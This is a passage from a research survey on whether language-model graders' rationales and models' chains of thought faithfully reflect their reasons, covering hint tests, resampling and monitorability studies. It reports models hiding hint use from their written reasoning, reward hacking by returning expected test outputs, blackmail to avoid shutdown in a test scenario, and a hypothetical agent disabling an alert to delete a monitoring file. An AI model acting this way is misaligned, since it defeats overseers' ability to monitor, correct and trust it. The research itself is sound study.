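A cue can also change the rationale and leave the verdict alone. Tapwal and colleagues, whose definition of a faithful explanation appeared earlier, tested for this with five small open-weight graders of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each grader compared two summaries of a document, usually two paraphrases by the same language model. The labels claimed that a language model had written one summary and a traditional extraction program the other. There were five conditions:

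- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: the labels in their official positions (for the paraphrases these were fictional too).
- Flip: the two labels swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge with no information in it.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels at first, then the official ones, with a chance to revise.

Let $X$ be the evidence in the texts, $C$ the labels, $r$ the ranking, $e$ the explanation and $\phi(e)$ some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely it resembles another explanation. Tapwal and colleagues call a grader cue-invariant if it satisfies two equations:

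$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X].$$

A grader violates the equation for $r$ if the labels change its rankings, and the equation for $e$ if they change its explanations on average. It can violate either one without the other.

The labels affected the rankings, but it isn't clear how. With an ordinary prompt and no labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. It preferred that summary in all 1,000 when the label credited it to a language model, and still in 800 when the researchers swapped the labels. If Gemma simply favoured summaries credited to language models, it should have chosen the other summary after the swap.

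To measure changes in the rationale, Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations from cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels. They converted each explanation to a vector that represents its meaning and defined the distance between two explanations $x$ and $y$ as

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}.$$

The paper reports drift of 0.75 to 0.81 for all five graders and concludes that they substantially rewrote their explanations. These figures are hard to believe as average distances, because they would require cosines between −0.5 and −0.62, with two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries pointing in nearly opposite directions. They may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. In a separate test that padded one summary with redundant text, drift under the ordinary prompt was a more believable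 0.14 to 0.18.

Rationales probably change while verdicts stay the same, but these numbers don't measure how much. They also don't distinguish a grader that fits its reasons to the labels from one that reaches the same verdict through different reasoning, or one that words the same reasons differently.

### Does it help to write the rationale first?

Researchers can test whether reasons written before a verdict influence it by changing the reasons and seeing what happens to the score. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, did this with graders that mark passages in a text, explain what is wrong with each, and rate each error's severity from 1 to 5 before giving an overall score. They edited the list of errors and had the grader produce the score again with the edited list held fixed.

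The scores often stayed the same. Raising the severity of every error by two points changed the score in 21% to 68% of cases, depending on the grader and the dataset. Adding a critical error that covered the whole text, with a comment that it "completely compromises the quality of this text", changed the score in 19% to 71% of cases. Deleting errors from the list occasionally lowered the score instead of raising it, typically in 1% to 3% of cases but in up to 18% for some combinations of grader and criterion. The graders generally reacted more to a harsher or milder tone in the comments than to changes in the severity numbers.

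A grader is arguably right to ignore an invented criticism, because it can still read the text and see that the criticism is false. But if it does, the list of errors can't be the whole basis for the score, even though the grader wrote the list first. A reader who infers that the text would have scored lower if its errors had been more serious will often be wrong about that grader.

Another approach is to ask how much of a verdict the grader's own marks on the rubric can explain. Feuer and colleagues, using the five-criterion comparisons described earlier, fitted the formula

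$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the mark on criterion $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the marks leave unexplained. They also tried a version with squares and products of the marks, and kept the better fit. The unexplained share of the variation in verdicts ranged from 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's share was still 70.8%.

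This somewhat overstates the problem, because the instructions let a grader weight the criteria differently for different questions, and a formula with fixed weights counts legitimate changes of weight as unexplained. A good fit would not prove faithfulness either. If a grader formed an overall impression and then marked every criterion to match, the formula would fit almost perfectly even though the marks had contributed nothing to the verdict. The data give some reason to suspect this, because most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, and it would be surprising if style and correctness were really so closely related.

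Writing reasons first doesn't reliably improve a grader's verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve graders with human judges in seven languages, measuring agreement by macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking for a rationale before each verdict raised agreement by 1.4 points on average when the grader judged all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when the grader judged each criterion in a separate call.

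The rationales did fit the verdicts, however. Mikhailov and colleagues showed a sample of them, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, to people who couldn't see the question or the answers, and asked which answer each rationale favoured. Where the grader's verdict was wrong by the human standard, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%.

We would expect the rationale to fit the verdict closely whether the reasons produced the verdict or the grader leaned towards a verdict from the start and wrote reasons that led there. Putting the rationale first doesn't rule out an early leaning, because a label or an expert's note in the prompt can affect the first word of the rationale as easily as the verdict.

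### Locking the evidence, and training for better reasons

Tapwal and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between rationale and verdict with a procedure they call Proof-Before-Preference. The grader first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not state a preference at this stage. The notes are then locked. Using only these notes, the grader assigns scores from 0 to 5, adds them up, and writes a justification that may refer only to the notes.

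Locking the evidence made the verdicts much more stable. When graders first saw swapped labels and then the official ones, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the ordinary prompt and in 5% to 22% with locked evidence. Telling graders to work through the four criteria without locking the evidence left the rate at 76% to 82%. In the tests that padded a summary or made its tone more confident, that instruction made graders easier to sway than the ordinary prompt did.

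But under the locked procedure, graders called between 824 and 937 of every 1,000 comparisons without labels ties, depending on the grader. Ties were usually the right answer because the summaries were paraphrases. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. A grader that always answered "tie" would be perfectly consistent but useless, so stability on near-identical texts is weak evidence that the procedure works when one text is better. The template also shows the labels while the grader writes its notes, so a label can still influence which evidence the grader collects, even though locking prevents it from revising that evidence later to suit its preference.

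Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. They tested only pairs of summaries, didn't repeat trials with different random seeds, reported no confidence intervals, and didn't have people check whether the explanations matched the labels. Their measures of the rationales also depend on the scoring program that compares the texts.

A grader's listed reasons are guaranteed to determine its score if a program calculates the score from them. Terentowicz and colleagues point to TIGERScore, in which a model lists errors with a penalty for each, and the score is the sum of the penalties. Its scores agree less with human judgments, which makes sense if other graders' scores also depend on features of the text that those graders detect but don't list.

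Another option is to train graders to give better reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, scored rationales on whether their claims were sound, whether they covered the important issues, and whether they supported the verdict. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer the better rationale, even when both led to the same correct verdict. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. General claims of correctness without concrete evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

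Sun and colleagues also changed an important point in an answer and checked whether the rationale changed with it. After training, the model based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. This makes the rationales more useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with an answer. But a rationale can follow changes in the answer without having produced the verdict, and Sun and colleagues say that their analyses do not establish faithfulness to the model's hidden decision process.

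### What a perfectly faithful rationale would explain

Suppose that a grader like TIGERScore assessed the response in which Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. It might list a single error, "the range should be 2 to 11", with a penalty of 4. The score is calculated from the listed penalties, so the list faithfully explains the score, but it doesn't mention the parameter names that misled Gemma. Now suppose that the grader also wrote "the model failed to trace the arithmetic", and that this judgment made it raise the penalty from 3 to 4. The rationale would still faithfully explain the verdict, even though it would be wrong about what caused Gemma's error.

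The reverse can happen too. A grader might mark the response down because a label dated it to 1950, and then write that the names min and max had misled Gemma. The grader would have fabricated its reason for the verdict but, as far as the renaming experiments show, correctly explained Gemma's error.

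## Does the graded model's chain of thought record its reasons?

A grader that reads only a response has to guess at causes such as the effect of Gemma's parameter names. But many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a grader that can read it may find the cause there. Because the graded model wrote this text in the same run as the answer, it could carry information about that run that no outside observer has. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. But a model can also write reasoning that leads to an answer it would have given anyway, and that text looks much the same as reasoning that determined the answer.

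### The hint test

The usual way to check is to plant a cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
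4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced a test in 2023 that puts a hint in the prompt and counts the chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves the hint out. As Young (2026) describes it in *Lie to Me*, some prompts suggested an answer from a supposed expert, and others contained worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern of position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay otherwise sceptical of this literature, accepts that if the answer changes with the bias while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the question can't be affecting the answer only through the written reasoning.

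Unlike today's reasoning models, those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a chain of thought that looks long and careful is not necessarily faithful. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting where exploiting hints earned reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

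Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The models were least likely to acknowledge hints based on consistency (35.5%) and on a user's opinion (53.9%). Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Which text the grader sees also matters. Reasoning models write "thinking" text first and then an answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 responses in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the thinking referred to the hint but the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The paper searched for keywords, so some of these references may be passing remarks, but a grader that sees only the answer would miss even those.

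A model's answer can change by chance from one run to the next, so a switch after a hint doesn't prove that the hint caused it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected problems that a model had got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of these problems. Some of the original switches probably happened by chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the chain of thought to record. Chance is less of a concern when the hint points to a wrong answer, because a model would rarely reach that answer by itself.

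### Cues that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent may also find one in an email or a file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and evidence of what the user would prefer to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer took the preferred side, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, and they didn't count a bare mention of the preference.

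All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

The 77-point gap may be misleading because OLMo seldom followed preferences that came through a tool. Many of its matching answers may have been coincidences, in which case the model had no decision to report. Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all responses to a cue that followed the preference without recording a decision. By that measure, the gap was smaller, at 3 to 21 points, but still present in every model. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became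 less open about preferences in the user's message.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might reason more openly about ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?". A model that answers "yes" to both, or "no" to both, contradicts itself.

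Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In one of these responses, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense. A grader that read only that response would find a coherent argument for a questionable convention. To see the inconsistency, it would also need the model's answer to the first question, which compared the same two places by hemisphere.

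To avoid counting random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and its mistakes went in the direction of its bias across similar questions. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These low rates are compatible with the 25% and 39% from the hint test because they are shares of all the pairs tried, whereas the hint test counts only cases where something is known to have affected the answer.

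They interpret the contradictions as post-hoc rationalization, in which the wording inclines the model to yes or no and the model then generates an argument for that answer. They acknowledge that reversing the question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then produce the answer. The reasoning would then be bad but faithful. However, they found that the model's internal states already partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. This makes rationalization more likely, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

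### Two routes from prompt to answer

When a model writes its answer, it can draw directly on the prompt as well as on its chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) bases its account of faithfulness on this fact. In faithful reasoning, information flows from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, whereas in a shortcut it flows directly from the prompt to the answer. Gemma's error about randomNum looks like a shortcut, because the model's worked steps were right but the range it then gave contradicted them.

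Jia and colleagues require three things of a faithful chain of thought:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning settles the answer, so the remaining uncertainty (entropy) $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: for someone who has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

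An unmentioned hint that changes the answer is a failure of completeness. To measure the shortcut, Jia and colleagues stop the answer from attending to the prompt and calculate how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big).$$

To measure the route through the reasoning, they stop the answer from attending to the chain of thought instead:

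$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A large value in the first formula therefore suggests a shortcut, and a large value in the second suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning. They also use gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change at each word, and compare the total for the prompt with the total for the chain of thought.

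The measures were checked on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. Four language model graders found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order. Blocking the chain of thought ranked them in the reverse order, and blocking the prompt gave erratic results when a model was almost certain of its answer. This is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time.

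Blocking the answer's access to the prompt leaves in place the internal states behind the chain of thought, which the model computed with access to the prompt. A hint in the prompt can therefore affect the answer through those states without appearing in the text of the chain of thought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, likewise found that concepts that helped to drive a model's answer did not always appear in its written reasoning.

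Training affects whether a model's plan appears in its chain of thought. Jia and colleagues rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by returning a table of the expected outputs, and after ordinary training their reasoning almost never showed this plan. When only the chain of thought in each response contributed directly to the training updates, the models still cheated, but the table appeared in their reasoning much more often.

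### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to counting a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it omits the hint, as the hint test does. No short text can list everything that affected a network's computation, so an omission may mean only that the explanation is incomplete. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

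They also gave the models more attempts. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts hardly helped. A grader normally sees only one attempt, so the 90% overstates how often it would see the hint mentioned. A model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would reach about 90% over 16 attempts.

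Their objection is right about the label. A derivation can help produce an answer and still omit why the model started reasoning toward that answer. But a reader of the rationale may want to know exactly that, and calling the explanation incomplete doesn't provide the missing reason.

### When the model needs its reasoning

A better defence of the chain of thought is that a model cannot do some tasks without one. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so if a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that planted hints had produced so much unfaithfulness because they were too easy: the model could take in the answer immediately and then rationalize it. They gave Gemini models hints that required a calculation to decode. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful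 requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports that the models followed these hints only slightly more often than chance, and that when they did, they often showed the work.

The evaluation organisation METR tested a similar idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and added a clue to each. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues took effort to decode, such as an email that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a puzzle. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found three in which the chain of thought plausibly contained neither the main steps nor any mention of using a clue.

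This is a strong result, but it relies on a relaxed definition of "faithful". In one of METR's invented examples, a model uses the clue "7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream. This counts as faithful because the calculation appears in what the model wrote. On the stricter test of whether the model mentioned the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. So a grader could correctly describe how the model calculated the answer and still be wrong about where the calculation came from. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, and notes that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more.

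Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model followed some of the simple hints, often without saying so. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answers without a hint. With complex hints, most models' rates of silent following fell close to their no-hint baselines. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always said so. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models failed to decode the complex hints or were less likely to use them after reasoning openly.

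Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. When the task was to decode a hint hidden in a multi-digit multiplication, a chain of thought improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. So a developer who has shown that one model must write out its reasoning for a task can't assume that its successor must too.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a more serious limit. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose among ten thyroid conditions, and studied patients for whom it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. The model couldn't have been rationalizing an answer it already had. They then sampled chains of thought with and without the sentence that gave the patient's sex. If $p_1$ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the sentence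 and $p_0$ the rate without it,

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is the smallest share of the correct responses that the sentence must have influenced. If accuracy falls from 50% to 40% when the sentence goes, for instance, $R$ is 20%. Among patients for whom the sentence raised accuracy by more than 8 points, $R$ averaged 19% for sex. It averaged 24% for another item in the record, a query about the hormone thyroxine. The chains of thought almost never used either item in their reasoning.

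Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model combined the patient's sex with its reasoning only after that reasoning was finished. They took chains of thought written without the sentence and added it at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence must have come earlier, by altering the reasoning as the model wrote it. Even so, it left no visible sign in the chain of thought. They expect a factor to become visible when the model has to spend several consecutive steps on that factor alone, which would explain why the complex hints were so easy to see. They tested models of up to 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

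### Wrong answers are the hardest case

If reading isn't enough to identify unfaithful chains of thought, a program might be able to. Angdembay and colleagues tested several automated measures on FaithCoT-Bench, a set of about 1,300 chains of thought that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

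When the model's final answer was correct, the more useful measures had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67. When the answer was wrong, as it was in 69% of the unfaithful examples, none did detectably better than chance. Knowing only whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as any of the purpose-built measures. A prompted language model did better overall, at 0.782, but its score also fell, from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones.

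One standard measure pointed the wrong way. It removes each of the $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the original answer $a^*$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|P(a^* \mid C) - P(a^* \mid C \text{ without step } i)\Big|.$$

A high value is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the steps. Used that way, the measure had an AUROC of 0.349, which is worse than chance (0.5). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a rationalization built around one particular answer fails without it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which used a similar test, had already warned that whether reasoning comes before or after the conclusion doesn't establish whether it is faithful.

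The labellers may have known which answers were wrong and been more suspicious of them, which would inflate the 69%. The margins of error are also wide enough that the automatic measures may have a modest ability to detect unfaithfulness in wrong answers. Still, people mostly ask a grader for a diagnosis when something has gone wrong, and the automatic measures haven't been shown to help in those cases. Human labels aren't definitive either, since, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes, no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists where the model's underlying reasoning is unknown.

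### What a grader can take from the reasoning

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that a chain of thought doesn't need to be fully faithful for most practical purposes, because what matters is what an observer can detect from it. That is reasonable for a grader that only flags misconduct. A grader that claims to identify the cause of the behaviour needs a more faithful chain of thought, and how faithful it is depends on the model and the task.

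A chain of thought's omission of a possible cause is often weak evidence that the cause had no effect. Suppose a grader thinks it equally likely that a hint did or didn't influence an answer, and that the model never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If the model acknowledges 25% of the hints that influence it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, a chain of thought that omits the hint lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to about 43%. If the model acknowledges 90%, as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did, the probability falls to about 9%.

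A stated reason is useful mainly as a hypothesis that the grader can test by changing the input. If an agent that deleted a monitoring file had written "this looks like old debug output" in its chain of thought, the grader would have a specific belief to investigate. But deleting a file takes one command and no deliberation, so the agent could have done it whether or not it held that belief. Suppose instead that the agent had traced which process read the file, worked out that deleting it would raise an alert, and disabled the alert first. It would have needed something like those steps to delete the file without raising an alert, so they would be good evidence that it knew the file was used for monitoring, but not of why it wanted the file gone.

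## Can a grader tell which reasoning steps mattered?

When an agent disables an alert before deleting a file, those steps may take up only a few lines of a chain of thought that is hundreds of lines long. To explain the deletion, a grader has to decide which lines influenced it, usually from their wording alone.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks its work twice during a geometry problem. At step 220 it checks whether it set up the problem wrongly, and at step 305 whether it gave point A the wrong coordinates. Step 305 uncovered a sign error and raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Step 220 left that chance unchanged, even though the two steps look about equally important.

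### Measuring importance by resampling

Researchers get such figures by resampling, which means letting the model continue many times from a chosen point in its own reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of single sentences this way:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, so that it can write something else instead.
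2. Discard the continuations that open with a sentence of much the same meaning.
3. Restore the original sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers with and without the sentence.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks calculations highest. The forced answer changes when a calculation is finished, but the plan may already have made that calculation inevitable. The main analysis covered only 20 chains of thought from one 14-billion-parameter model, but it shows that "important" has to be defined before anyone can judge whether a grader picked out the important steps.

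Du and colleagues define importance as a step's advantage over whatever the model would have written on average. Let $V(s)$ be the share of continuations from point $s$ that end in the original final answer, and $Q(s,a)$ the share when the next step is $a$. Then

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which for step 305 is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

A step that the model nearly always takes has a low advantage, even if reaching the answer depends heavily on it. If the model takes step $a$ with probability $\pi$, the loss from making it take some other step is $A(s,a)/(1-\pi)$. In an invented example, a model takes a certain step 90% of the time, and reaches its answer in 80% of continuations with the step and 30% without it. Then $V$ is 0.75 and the advantage is only 0.05, but the loss from taking another step is 0.5. A grader could reasonably call this step crucial, even though that would be wrong by Du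 and colleagues' measure.

### How well graders did

Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each step of small Qwen3 models' answers to mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if it lastingly changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set qualified. These labels are fairly reliable, because when they split the continuations in half, 97% to 99% of the steps identified from one half held up in the other.

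Four graders of up to 32 billion parameters then received the question, the target answer, the whole response and one step from it. They had to rate, from −1 to 1, how much that step had changed the chance of the final answer. The prompt included a warning that most steps are routine. Du and colleagues scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a grader ranks the consequential steps above the others. The best grader, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect grader would score only about 0.6. When the graders instead estimated the chance before and after each step, the difference between their estimates did no better than a random ranking at any grader size.

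Training the graders on measured examples helped mostly with responses that had a wrong final answer, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 for correct responses. Among the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, which is about as good as the measurements allow, compared with 8% to 16% in correct responses.

This result is encouraging for people who want to diagnose failures, but Du and colleagues suspect that an easy clue partly explains it. In wrong responses, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, as if the model had made up an answer at the end instead of working towards it. A grader that points to that step has found where the error appeared, but still has to explain it. Some wrong answers may have no decisive step. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B approached its wrong answer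 gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%.

None of these graders was a frontier model, and the untrained ones improved with size, so a stronger grader would probably do better. However, the trained graders did about equally well at every size, which suggests that the wording contains limited information about a step's importance. That makes sense, because a step's importance depends on what else the model might have written, which the grader can't see.

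People find a similar task hard too. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with degrees which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had stated the same fact, but removing it made no difference. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan what to find first.

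This test may be too harsh, since it counts any change in the meaning of the next sentence, even if the model would have mentioned the 60 metres soon afterwards. It does not measure effects on the final answer. But the participants, like most readers, had looked for a logical connection when they were being tested on a causal one.

Graders can also fail to detect missing steps. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini all gave overly high scores to chains of thought from which the researchers had deleted middle steps. The reference scores used for comparison also came from GPT-4.1, but for those it had information about what was missing.

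### Thinking that comes after the answer

Steps that look like careful thought are probably the easiest to overrate. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at various points and made them answer. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the models could often give their eventual answer almost from the start, before a grader reading the same text could tell what it would be. The grader may have read the text correctly, because the text might give no sign that the model had settled on an answer.

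On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's early answers and the grader's predictions improved at about the same rate, so the model seems to have used its reasoning to reach its answers. At least some of its "wait" and "aha" moments were also genuine. They occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot, although they didn't reliably coincide with the shifts.

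*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how changing the numbers in a reasoning step affected the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers tested each step both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote for a set of mathematics problems had almost no effect. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work, which a grader might well have praised. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

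Changing numbers may understate the importance of steps with few numbers, and the method relies on forced answers. But another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy after Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, so many of those steps were unnecessary.

### A motive that made little difference

A grader is even more likely to single out a sentence that states a motive than one that checks a result. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studies a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some chains of thought that ended in blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A grader could reasonably quote that sentence as the motive.

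After such a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea a few lines later, so removing it once isn't enough to test its effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, then compared outcomes. They tested four reasoning models, with 20 chains of thought from each and 100 continuations per sentence.

The sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as those proposing an email that threatened to expose the affair, had larger effects.

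Resampling makes this result more convincing than an ordinary edit would. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the sentences often had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. A null result from a handwritten edit could therefore just mean that the edit was unlike what the model would have written there.

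Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation played a part. The prompt always included the threat of shutdown, and a model could respond to that threat without writing a sentence about survival. But the experiment does undermine a rationale that quotes the survival sentence as what led to blackmail.

Sometimes a grader has no single sentence to quote as the cause of an answer. Macar and colleagues also took chains of thought in which a hint had swayed the answer without being mentioned, and gave the same model their opening parts without the hint. The longer the part, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also affected what the model left out. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint, and a grader can't quote a reconsideration that is missing from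 the text.

### A leaked answer, considered and rejected

Graders can also misread explicit statements in a chain of thought. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions and had a monitor look for misbehaviour in the reasoning. In one case, metadata above the question listed the answer as C. The model wrote that its own analysis gave B, that the metadata might be wrong, and that it would keep to its analysis. The monitor still flagged the model for "a reliance on the metadata answer without adequate justification".

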